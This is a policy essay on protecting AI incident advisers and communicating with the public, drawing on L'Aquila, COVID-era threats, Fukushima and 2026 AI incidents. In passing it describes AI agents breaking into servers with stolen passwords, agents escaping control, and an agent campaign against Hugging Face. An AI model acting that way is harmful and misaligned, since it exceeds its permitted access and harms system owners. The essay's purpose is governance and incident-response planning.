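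On some nights, the only person who can answer a question will still have a conflict of interest. The panel should accept the answer, disclose the conflict beside it in the written advice, and have someone else check the answer by morning.

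## How can advisers be protected from prosecution, retaliation and abuse?

A government can protect its advisers from most lawsuits by promising to pay their legal costs and any damages. It can also define a panel's duties clearly, so that an honest error is less likely to be mistaken for a crime. It has much less control over whether advisers lose access to a developer's models or receive death threats. Experts who fear any of this may refuse to join an AI panel, or join and say as little as possible.

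The best-known prosecution of scientific advisers followed the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in central Italy. The scientists were not charged with failing to predict the earthquake, though people often describe the case that way, and higher courts cleared them all.

### The meeting at L'Aquila

The area had about 50 small earthquakes in January 2009, at least 60 in February and more than 100 in March (Crispi, 2018, *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*). A local technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, said his measurements of radon gas pointed to a strong earthquake soon, and residents grew alarmed. After a magnitude 4.1 shock on 30 March, the regional civil protection office announced that it expected no more shocks, though no seismologist could have known that.

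Guido Bertolaso, who ran the national Civil Protection Department, called members of the Major Risks Committee, the state's top scientific advisers on disasters, to L'Aquila the next day. In a wiretapped phone call he described the meeting as a "media operation" to reassure people, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto L'Aquila, Bertolaso assolto dall'accusa di omicidio colposo*.

Shortly before the experts met on 31 March, Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said in a television interview that the tremors were normal for the area and posed no danger, and that the steady release of energy was a good sign. The experts were more careful. In minutes quoted by Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto L'Aquila, il verbale della commissione*, the seismologist Claudio Eva said that nobody could rule out an earthquake in a seismic area like L'Aquila. The volcanologist Franco Barberi saw no reason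 to treat a run of small shocks as a sign of a big one. De Bernardinis did not correct his interview statements at the press conference after the meeting.

Many local families usually went outdoors after a strong shock, in case a worse one followed. One shock came late on 5 April and another just after midnight, but some people who had heard the reassurances stayed inside. The magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April and killed 309 people.

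### What the courts held

In October 2012 Judge Marco Billi convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested. He also banned them from public office for life and ordered them to pay €450,000 each in compensation, according to *Opening Editorial*, a journal article about the trial. Luciano Maiani, the physicist who by then headed the committee, resigned in protest the next day.

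According to Scotti's *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial*, the judge, Billi, accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, but held that the defendants had assessed the risk carelessly and left people too sure that no strong earthquake was coming. He reasoned that if science cannot predict an earthquake, it cannot rule one out either.

Billi also had to decide whether the reassurance had caused each death, so he heard relatives describe what the victims used to do after a shock and what they did that night. He excluded some victims, including an elderly woman whose roof fell too quickly for any precaution to have saved her.

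| Court | The six experts | De Bernardinis |
|---|---|---|
| Trial court, October 2012 | Guilty, six years | Guilty, six years |
| Appeal court, November 2014 | Cleared | Guilty over 13 deaths and cleared over 16; two years, suspended |
| Court of Cassation, November 2015 | Acquittals upheld | Conviction upheld |

The appeal judges examined what each person had said instead of treating the meeting as one collective act. They found that the experts' opinions matched the scientific knowledge of the time, and that the experts were not to blame for what De Bernardinis had told viewers, because informing the public was the Civil Protection Department's job. They faulted him for making scientific claims outside his expertise, before hearing the experts, and for reassuring people without good grounds.

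The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for criminal cases, made the acquittals final on 20 November 2015, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court* by INGV, the Italian geophysics institute where two of the six worked. In the most important passage of its reasons, quoted in Cavallo (2016), *Qualche considerazione sulla sentenza di Appello*, the court held that scientists must be completely free while exploring a question, and that their responsibility to society begins when their work becomes public.

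Crispi objects that De Bernardinis told the interviewer he was speaking as an operations man, not as a scientist. Crispi also thinks the judges asked whether De Bernardinis could foresee that people would feel reassured, when they should have asked whether he could foresee the deaths. The second is a serious objection to a manslaughter conviction. Even if the courts should not have treated the interview as a crime, it was bad practice, because De Bernardinis announced the answer before the experts had discussed the question.

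Lucy Jones, a US Geological Survey seismologist, agreed with the six scientists' acquittal on appeal but told Physics World, in *L'Aquila verdict quashed*, that her colleagues should not take it as a vindication. She thought scientists had to take responsibility for how others communicated their information. Any of the six could have contradicted the interview that evening, and doing so might have saved lives.

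Other cases went on for years. A court acquitted Bertolaso in 2016. A civil court ordered the government to compensate some families because of De Bernardinis's statements (L'Unione Sarda, *L'Aquila earthquake, government sentenced to compensate the victims' families*). In 2024, a court rejected a claim over the deaths of seven students and ordered their relatives to pay legal costs (ANSA, *Court rules 7 victims at fault over earthquake deaths*, 2024).

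Vague wording had made the experts easier to prosecute. The law listed "prediction" of disasters among the civil protection service's tasks without saying clearly what that meant for disasters nobody can predict. The government rewrote the definition by decree in May 2012, during the trial, and Scotti thinks the new wording would probably not have supported a manslaughter conviction. The trial judge also took the invitation to the meeting to cover how to warn the population, but the appeal judges found that it had not mentioned communication at all. An AI panel's terms of reference should therefore state that members estimate risks and don't guarantee outcomes, and should name the person who will inform the public.

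### Retaliation by politicians

American politicians have used Congress to pursue a scientific adviser. Anthony Fauci, who advised two presidents during COVID-19, appeared before a Senate committee on 29 July 2026 and invoked his right against self-incrimination more than 100 times. On 6 August the committee's Republican majority voted to refer him to the Justice Department for contempt. The committee's chairman, Rand Paul, had repeatedly threatened to put him "behind bars", according to *Anthony Fauci and the Justice Department* (Brandenburg, 2026).

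Fauci already had about the strongest protection an American adviser can get. President Biden had pardoned him in advance for any federal crimes connected with his public service between 2014 and 19 January 2025. But the pardon doesn't cover state crimes or anything he said later, as Battiston and Sitia (2026) point out in *Fauci in the jaws of a new inquisition*. Prosecutors had not charged him when the article appeared in October, but the pardon couldn't protect him from being called to hearings. Battiston and Sitia argue that such treatment will deter the best experts from advising governments in the next crisis. They offer no evidence that anyone has refused yet, but Maiani's resignation suggests that the worry is realistic.

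### Threats and violence

In October 2021, the journal *Nature* published a survey of scientists who had spoken publicly about COVID-19, with 321 responses from 20 countries. Of the respondents, 47 (15%) had received death threats, according to The National's *Scientists reveal scale of death threats over Covid-19 comments* (2021), and more than a fifth had received threats of physical or sexual violence. About 81% reported at least occasional personal attacks.

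Those rates probably overstate how common abuse was among scientists in general, because *Nature* didn't draw a random sample and people with a bad experience had more reason to answer. *Science* later surveyed people who had published research on the virus, whether or not they had spoken to the media, and 38% of the 510 who replied reported some kind of attack. But members of an AI panel that recommended closing a popular service would be more like the scientists in *Nature*'s survey, because the public would know their names and dislike the advice.

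Three named advisers had much worse experiences than online insults.

- **Chris Whitty.** Two men grabbed and jostled England's chief medical officer in a London park in June 2021 and filmed it. Police charged both. One received a suspended sentence of eight weeks, and the other went to prison for eight weeks.
- **Jonathan Van-Tam.** Whitty's deputy told the UK inquiry that people had threatened to cut his family's throats. Police asked the family to leave home for a few days while they looked for those responsible.
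- **Marc Van Ranst.** In May 2021 Jürgen Conings, a Belgian soldier, took rocket launchers and other weapons from a barracks after threatening the virologist. The authorities moved Van Ranst and his family to a safe house, and hundreds of police and soldiers searched for Conings. Searchers found his body about a month later. He had been on a terrorism watchlist and still had access to the weapons.

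The police took all three cases seriously, but Van Ranst's family lost a month of normal life, and the state was already watching the person who endangered them. Before anyone threatens its members, a panel could, at little cost, give each one a police contact, help them take their home addresses off public registers, and pay somebody else to read their messages during an incident.

Keeping advisers' names secret for a day or two, though not for months as SAGE did in 2020, would give their families time to prepare.

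### What AI advisers risk

AI advisers would face some risks that earthquake scientists didn't, mostly because a private company owns the evidence.

| Risk | Protection available | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a confidentiality agreement | Exceptions written into the agreement | US trade secrets law protects only some warnings |
| Lawsuit over the advice | Government indemnity or immunity | May not cover advice to a company |
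| Loss of a job | Whistleblower laws | Written for people who report wrongdoing |
| Loss of model access | Safe-harbour agreement | Voluntary, and can't guarantee future invitations |
| Competition law | Rivals report to the panel separately | Joint action needs approval, which can take months |
| Attention from hostile states | Separate devices, security briefings | The risk may last longer than the panel |
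| Records used in court | A law keeping the advice out of lawsuits | No such law appears to exist for AI panels |

A panel member may learn from a developer's logs that an AI agent has broken into a hospital's computer systems and that nobody has told the hospital. The member's confidentiality agreement should let them warn the hospital or the government if the developer fails to do so within a few hours. Without that clause, the member would have to rely on the general law. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose trade secrets to an official in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law, and when an AI agent acts by itself it is often unclear whether anyone has broken the law.

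British departments commonly promise members of their advisory committees that they won't have to pay damages personally if they acted honestly, in good faith and without recklessness. American law goes further by generally requiring anyone who claims that a federal employee's carelessness harmed them to sue the government instead. It counts people who act for an agency temporarily and without pay as employees.

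Neither arrangement was designed for an outsider who advises a company's chief executive. The developer should therefore indemnify the panel and promise not to sue its members, since an indemnity is little use if the company paying it is also suing them. An indemnity cannot protect members from prison, which was the danger at L'Aquila.

California's SB 53 forbids the developers of the most powerful models to punish staff who report a catastrophic danger, but it protects only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have covered contractors and unpaid advisers. The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors, volunteers and former staff, and makes an employer prove that a dismissal was not retaliation. But it protects only reports of breaches of EU law, and lawyers disagree about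 whether the AI Act covers escaped AI agents.

Both laws protect people who report wrongdoing, so they also leave out a panel member who simply puts the danger at 10% when the developer hoped for 1%. A professor whose university depends on the developer's money would be better protected by a contract in which the university promises not to penalise panel members for their advice.

**Model access.** *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of seven AI developers in 2024 and found that none gave outside researchers a comprehensive safe harbour, meaning a promise not to punish research done in good faith. The companies' terms generally banned the kind of testing needed to find dangerous behaviour, and researchers who did it could lose their accounts. Meta kept the final say on whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI and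 Anthropic widened their protections after Klyman and colleagues circulated or published their work.

Klyman and colleagues recommend a legal promise not to sue and a technical promise not to suspend or slow vetted researchers' accounts. A panel's contract could include both. It could also bar a developer from withdrawing credits or access from members or their employers for a year after an incident, unless an independent reviewer consents. But it couldn't force the developer to invite anyone back, and METR and Redwood's researchers admitted that they feared not being invited back.

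**Competition law.** American and European law forbid rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, and an agreement by several developers to withdraw their models on the same night could look like a breach. Sharing release dates or prices on a panel call would also be risky. To reduce these risks, each company could send its evidence to the panel separately, receive the same advice, and make its own decision. If safety required a joint shutdown, the US government could approve a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims. It approved one for medical supplies in 2020, but that agreement took effect five months after the president declared an emergency, so officials should draft one for AI now.

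Hostile states have reason to spy on panel members, who may know about security flaws that nobody has fixed. In January 2021 Google reported that North Korean hackers had spent months posing as security researchers, with a blog and social media accounts, to send real researchers infected files. Panel members should read evidence only on laptops that the panel supplies and wipes afterwards, and should never keep copies. These precautions do less to protect the advisers themselves, some of whom may have relatives living under the government concerned. Those members need to be able to refuse a particular incident without giving a reason.

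Hoefer's point that a candid incident report could help a plaintiff or a prosecutor applies equally to a panel's minutes. In aviation, US law bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages, though they can still use the underlying facts. English courts, by contrast, have admitted British air accident reports as evidence. An AI law could follow the American rule by keeping the panel's opinions out of civil cases while leaving the developer's logs available. Victims would lose very little, because the logs are better evidence than the panel's hurried opinions of them.

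### When an adviser should answer for bad advice

Protection shouldn't cover deliberate misconduct. Etzel (2026), in *Former Fauci aide pleads guilty to COVID-19 conspiracy*, reported that David Morens, a former senior adviser to Fauci, admitted conspiring to defraud the United States. Morens used private email to avoid public records requests. An AI adviser who destroyed notes, hid shares in the developer or lied about what the logs showed should also be open to prosecution. The case for punishing recklessness is almost as strong, for instance when an adviser assures the public that a system is safe without having seen any evidence.

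A bad outcome doesn't prove that the advice was bad. Suppose an expert correctly puts the chance of serious damage at 3% in each of 30 separate incidents. The chance that at least one of them goes badly is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. A rule that punished experts whenever harm followed a low estimate would probably punish this expert for correct estimates.

Such a rule would also push experts to exaggerate danger, because it would punish them for reassuring people but not for frightening them. In January 2013, three months after the L'Aquila convictions, officials in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany urged people to spend the night outdoors because a strong shock might follow a recent one, but none came. The officials may have been right to be careful, but some Italian commentators blamed the warning on fear of prosecution. The equivalent for an AI panel would be advising every hospital to switch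 off every doubtful model.

Honest mistakes should have professional consequences rather than criminal ones. SAGE's scientists underestimated how fast COVID-19 was spreading, and a public inquiry questioned them about it under oath without threatening to jail them for being wrong. After each incident, a panel could review and publish its estimates, and drop members whose estimates are repeatedly poor.

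If advisers are protected from lawsuits, people harmed by careless advice can still sue the government or the developer, which made the decision and has more money than an individual adviser. Italy's civil courts, for example, held the state liable for what De Bernardinis had said. This answers the strongest objection to protecting advisers, which is that victims would have no one to sue.

Anyone who later judges an adviser should ask what that person could have known at the time. This is easy to establish if the panel kept the briefing page, the hour each record arrived and every member's written estimate. An honest adviser would probably need this file more than a prosecutor would, though advisers may worry that it will be used against them. At L'Aquila, for example, the minutes showed that Eva had refused to rule out an earthquake.

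## Who should speak to the public, and what should they say before the facts are known?

The decision-maker should announce the decision, with a scientist alongside to explain the evidence. At L'Aquila, one official tried to do both before the experts had met. An early statement can be short, but it needs to cover what the speaker knows and doesn't know, what responders are doing, what people should do, and when the next update will come. Speakers often leave out what they don't know because they fear losing trust. Experiments suggest that admitting uncertainty usually reduces trust only a little, and that having to withdraw a confident claim reduces it more.

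### Choosing a voice

| Speaker | What they offer | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | Can give orders and is answerable for them | May reassure people too early, and can't take technical questions |
| Chief scientific adviser | Can explain evidence and take hard questions | The public may think the scientist is in charge |
| Panel chair | Has heard all the evidence and the disagreements | Few people know who the chair is |
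| Company whose AI is involved | Usually learns the facts first | Has the most to lose from telling them |
| Victim | Has its own records | Sees only its side of the incident |

Several of these people will probably speak whether or not anyone plans it, so they should agree beforehand who covers what. A company can speak for itself as long as the incident affects nobody else. Once people outside the company have to do something, such as stop using a service, a minister should give the instruction.

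When the volcano La Soufrière began exploding on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe in July 1976, scientists spoke to the public individually and contradicted each other. Robert Brousse, a geologist, reported that the ash contained fresh volcanic glass, a sign that magma was rising. Claude Allègre, who directed the Paris institute that monitored the volcano, also thought a deadly eruption was possible. Haroun Tazieff, who ran the institute's volcano section and was famous for his films about eruptions, insisted that the explosions were only steam. On 15 August the prefect, the French government's representative, ordered some 70,000 people to leave. The scientists kept attacking each other in the press while the evacuees waited for months. No major eruption came, and later analysis showed that the glass Brousse reported was old.

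Tazieff was right about the outcome, but the evidence did not justify his confidence. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) uses the monitoring data to estimate that, at the end of August 1976, the chance of no eruption was about 50% and the chance of a magmatic eruption or blast was about 40%. The islanders instead heard two opposing forecasts, each stated as certain. If one spokesman had given them those odds, both the evacuation and a quiet volcano in November would have made sense to them.

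John Beddington, Britain's chief scientific adviser, had a similar problem after the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, because governments were giving their citizens different advice. France told its people to leave the Tokyo area. On 15 March, four days after the earthquake, Beddington spoke by phone to Britons at the embassy in Tokyo and took their questions, and the embassy published the transcript. He described a reasonable worst case, in which an explosion would throw radioactive material about 500 metres into the air and the serious danger would stay within about 30 km. At Chernobyl, he said, a fire had carried the material to a height of about 9 km. He said that even if the wind blew towards Tokyo and it rained, the answer to whether the city would have a problem was "unequivocally no."

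The calls worked well because listeners heard the assumptions as well as the conclusion, and could ask about whatever frightened them. Beddington held several more. But in the same week the Foreign Office advised Britons in Tokyo to consider leaving, mainly because supplies and transport might fail, and many people must have found that hard to reconcile with his advice. His word "unequivocally" was also too strong. Later that month a Japanese official privately worked out a worse scenario, in which a pool of spent fuel failed and people up to 250 km away, including in Tokyo, might have needed to leave. That didn't happen, and the public learned of the scenario only the following year.

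An adviser on an AI incident would struggle to give a briefing as clear as Beddington's, because an escaped AI agent has no equivalent of a 30 km radius. But the adviser should still be able to use his method of stating a worst case, what it assumes and what it would mean for the listener.

### What the first statement should contain

Take the invented British developer whose 200 test agents used stolen passwords to log in to a hosting company's servers. The developer learned of this at 4 p.m., and by 7 p.m. the chief executive had decided to keep the related commercial service open with a new safeguard. At 7:30 p.m. the developer could publish this:

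> This afternoon AI agents we were testing used stolen passwords to log in to at least three servers belonging to customers of a hosting company. We stopped all the agents at 4:09 p.m. We don't yet know whether they reached other servers or left anything running. Our commercial agent is related to the model involved. We have not finished checking whether it has ever done anything similar, so from tonight a person must approve its first login to any system. If you use it, expect requests for approval and refuse any you don't recognise. The hosting company is phoning the owners of the three servers. We will publish another update at 11 p.m., even if we have nothing new.

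Because the statement says "at least," the 11 p.m. update would add two servers, bringing the total to the five the panel knew of by 10 p.m., without correcting anything. The statement also leaves out the developer's theory that an attacker had hidden commands in a web page. The panel ruled that theory out at 10 p.m., so publishing it at 7:30 would have made the developer look careless or dishonest.

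The harder decision is whether to publish the panel's 1–10% estimate of very large damage. Customers could act on it by limiting what the agents may spend. But it would become the headline, probably without the words "low confidence", and the panel expected to revise it overnight. The developer should tell customers that evening to limit the agents' spending, and publish the estimate with the next morning's evidence. If closing the service had been the only protection, customers would have had a much stronger claim to see the estimate immediately.

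Someone should also prepare a message for withdrawing an alert before any alert is sent. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones across the state a false alert about an incoming ballistic missile. It had no prepared message for withdrawing an alert and took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them with readers of the BBC News website. Participants read a figure on a subject such as unemployment or global warming, with or without a statement that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from vague wording, and a numerical range did little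 harm. So a speaker should prefer "between three and ten servers" to "we can't be sure how many servers".

Kreps and Kriner (2020), in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, got more mixed results from five survey experiments about COVID-19 projections with more than 6,000 Americans. In some experiments, emphasising uncertainty reduced trust. Playing it down won more support at first, but the gain shrank or reversed when people learned that the projection had changed.

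An emergency speaker probably needs to worry most about later information contradicting what they said. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. They gave 328 British adults a government announcement about how well a vaccine worked, worded either with certainty or with its uncertainties, and then gave everyone conflicting information. Trust in the government and intention to get vaccinated both fell further among people who had read the certain version. The difference was a modest 0.34 standard deviations for each.

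The participants read short texts on a screen, and the trials measured what they said rather than what they did. None of them had to decide whether to leave home that night. Still, the experiments provide little support for the common fear among officials that the public can't cope with "we don't know yet".

Telling the public that experts disagree is riskier than giving a range of estimates. Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed 48 studies in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* and found that error ranges and probabilities mostly had neutral or positive effects, while portraying scientists as being in conflict tended to have negative ones. The Guadeloupe case fits this pattern. A panel still has reason not to hide its dissenters, because they may go to the newspapers and are sometimes right. A single speaker can say that five of six members think the risk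 is small, then explain why the sixth disagrees and which result will settle the question.

### Hugging Face and OpenAI in July

Hugging Face published its first statement on 16 July 2026, three days after it had cut off the attacker and before it knew whose agents had carried out the attack. It said the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company was still checking whether customers' data was involved and promised to contact any customers affected. It had found no sign of tampering with the public models that people download, which is probably what most of its users wanted to know.

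The company then added details as evidence arrived. It released a 23-page report in late July, according to Fortune (2026), and corrected how long it had said the attack lasted. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the whole campaign took about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face's systems. This distinction matters because it determines which days of logs a responder has to search. No one has measured how the correction affected people's trust in the company, but its first statement made no promises that the company later had to take back.

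The Record pointed out that OpenAI's first public account, on 21 July, differed from Hugging Face's. OpenAI described stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face had described a malicious dataset that ran code in its processing system. The contradiction was confusing, but it let outsiders see which parts of the story needed checking. If Hugging Face, the victim, had agreed to speak only through OpenAI, nobody else would have noticed the difference.

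The bigger weakness in OpenAI's communication was that it didn't say when it would publish its findings. At a press event on 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions, saying the company was still investigating. The next day OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date (Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Meanwhile Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research posted 13 points he wanted explored, and a security company listed eight unanswered questions, including which models were involved. The report came out 33 days after the promise. A complex investigation can easily take that long, but OpenAI could have set a date for a partial update, even if it expected to have little to report.

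### What "no evidence" means

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technology outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

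How much "no evidence of an attack" should reassure people depends on how hard investigators have looked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials start by thinking there is a 20% chance of an attack. If two hours of searching would reveal only one attack in ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 18%. If three days of searching would reveal nine in ten, finding nothing lowers it to about 2%. "No evidence of an attack" would be true in both cases, so the speaker should also say what investigators have checked and what they still have to check.

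The denials also ruled out less than many listeners probably assumed. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage, but the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to urgent patching of flaws that AI had found. AI therefore contributed indirectly to the NSA's outage, even though neither an attack nor a malfunctioning model caused it. People who had heard only "no cyberattack" could reasonably feel that someone had withheld AI's role from them.

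### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

Two separate discoveries became public within a week, and people kept confusing them.

Anthropic shared its findings with several cryptographers on 16 November. One concerned lattices, the mathematics behind "post-quantum" encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Rumours spread, some claiming that AI was close to breaking encryption altogether. On the weekend of 28–29 November, the Cryptography Incident Review Group appeared online. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that its site listed 21 members and a statement marked "Forthcoming", but did not explain how the group would choose incidents or publish findings. An Anthropic employee had posted about the site, and then had to explain that the group was independent and that the post was not a hint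 of anything.

The statement came on 30 November, when Anthropic published its research, and it was very good. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that Anthropic's attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be nowhere near enough. The group added that somebody would probably improve the attack soon, and advised organisations to keep adopting the new standards at the highest security level they could support.

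Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a group formed to calm people fed the speculation by existing. She thinks responsible communication sometimes means waiting, and that everyone should have waited for the disclosure. She is right about the commentators, but the group would have done better to start a year earlier. A panel that has already published its rules and a few routine statements can put up a page without anyone reading it as a sign of catastrophe.

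The other discovery was more serious, and the public still doesn't have the details. On 2 December the NSA told the owners of systems that hold classified information to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption at once. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, and it called these discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The same day the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

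Both messages can be true, because a spy agency may already be storing encrypted secrets to read in a few years, so the owners of those secrets have to hurry, while someone checking a bank balance doesn't. But the agencies didn't explain this to readers. Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, presented the NSA as disagreeing with its own government, and Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts were trying to reassure people. Bitcoin fell and cybersecurity shares rose, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*.

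Britain's message was clearer. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice research, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026). For the public, he said that there was no immediate threat, that people generally shouldn't worry about their bank accounts, and that devices with automatic updates would get the better encryption without their owners doing anything. For organisations, he said that the existing deadlines still applied and were not optional. The prime minister's office backed the American assessment the same day and added that the danger was not imminent, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). Whitehouse had the easier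 task, since he spoke a day later and could see what had confused people.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not speak in detail until 5 December, when they said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some widely used encryption while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and exact dates, and named no algorithms. An American official told Axios that "people don't need to hoard food", which suggests that the public had been alarmed that week.

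### When to withhold detail

The companies were right to withhold the methods, because publishing them would have given attackers a tool that defenders couldn't quickly block. But they needed to say something, because organisations need a reason to replace their encryption urgently.

It is less clear that they should have withheld the names of the affected algorithms. The names would have helped engineers decide what to replace first, but would also have shown rival researchers where to look. Hints were getting out anyway, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected them. The head of Cloudflare, an internet company that had been briefed, advised people to assume that the two most common kinds of encryption were affected. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred a likely target from the NSA's own guidance. Outsiders don't know whether these guesses were right, so they can't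 tell whether withholding the names after 3 December still protected much.

Soghoian also noted that NIST, which writes the civilian standards, issued only one short statement, late on 3 December, and did not link to it from its home page. By his account, the experts who had been told were sworn to secrecy and risked being cut off from further information if they spoke.

In an AI incident, a reasonable rule is to withhold a detail only if it would help attackers more than defenders and defenders can protect themselves without it. Someone with no stake in the decision should check both conditions, and two or three security-cleared panel members could do this. In December the companies and the government consulted each other about disclosure, but both had interests at stake. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and Soghoian doubts that the existing US process for deciding whether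 to reveal security flaws covers attacks on the underlying mathematics.

Any decision to keep a weakness secret should also have a review date. For ordinary software flaws, researchers commonly give the maker about 90 days to issue a fix before they publish. Replacing encryption takes much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their own changes in the first half of 2027, and Britain's target for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. People should not have to wait until 2030 to learn which algorithms were weak, so the government could commit to reconsidering the secrecy every three months.

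### False claims and fake officials

While officials are silent, other people make things up, and AI has made that easier. Horton (2026) reports in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* that researchers at CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's security centre, interviewed 25 experts and simulated a security incident to see how AI-driven falsehoods develop in real time. They counted at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which AI had played a part, through deepfakes, networks of automated accounts, or false material planted for chatbots to learn from. They want the government to set severity thresholds for such campaigns and agree on data-sharing with AI companies in advance.

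We can't tell from the count how many people believed the falsehoods or whether AI made much difference. One of the 15 cases was the murder of three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024. A false name for the attacker and a false claim that he was an asylum seeker spread within hours. Police said that the suspect had been born in Cardiff. The next day they said that the name was wrong, but riots began that evening. They could not publish his real name because he was 17, and a judge lifted that restriction only on 1 August. Ordinary lies were enough to cause most of this. The police released some correct facts early, so speed isn't a complete answer, though a longer silence would surely have been worse.

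During an AI incident, many people will ask a chatbot what is going on, and that chatbot may be the one involved. The CETaS researchers recommend prominent warnings when users ask about an unfolding event. The developer should go further and have its chatbot link to the official statement, because during an incident people cannot rely on a model's own assurance that it is safe.

People also need to know that an official message is real. In January 2024 someone took over the US Securities and Exchange Commission's X account and posted that it had approved new bitcoin funds, and bitcoin's price jumped before the agency denied it. The NCSC's website, which also lists its *Cryptographic agility* (2026), has a standing page on checking whether a contact really comes from the centre. At almost no cost, a panel could similarly choose one web address before any incident and publish everything there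 first. Its posts elsewhere would only link to that address, and journalists would have a phone number to call back to check a message.

Panel members and company staff should agree not to post hints before the first statement is out. The Anthropic employee's post in November was apparently innocent, but the new group still lost control of its announcement because of it.
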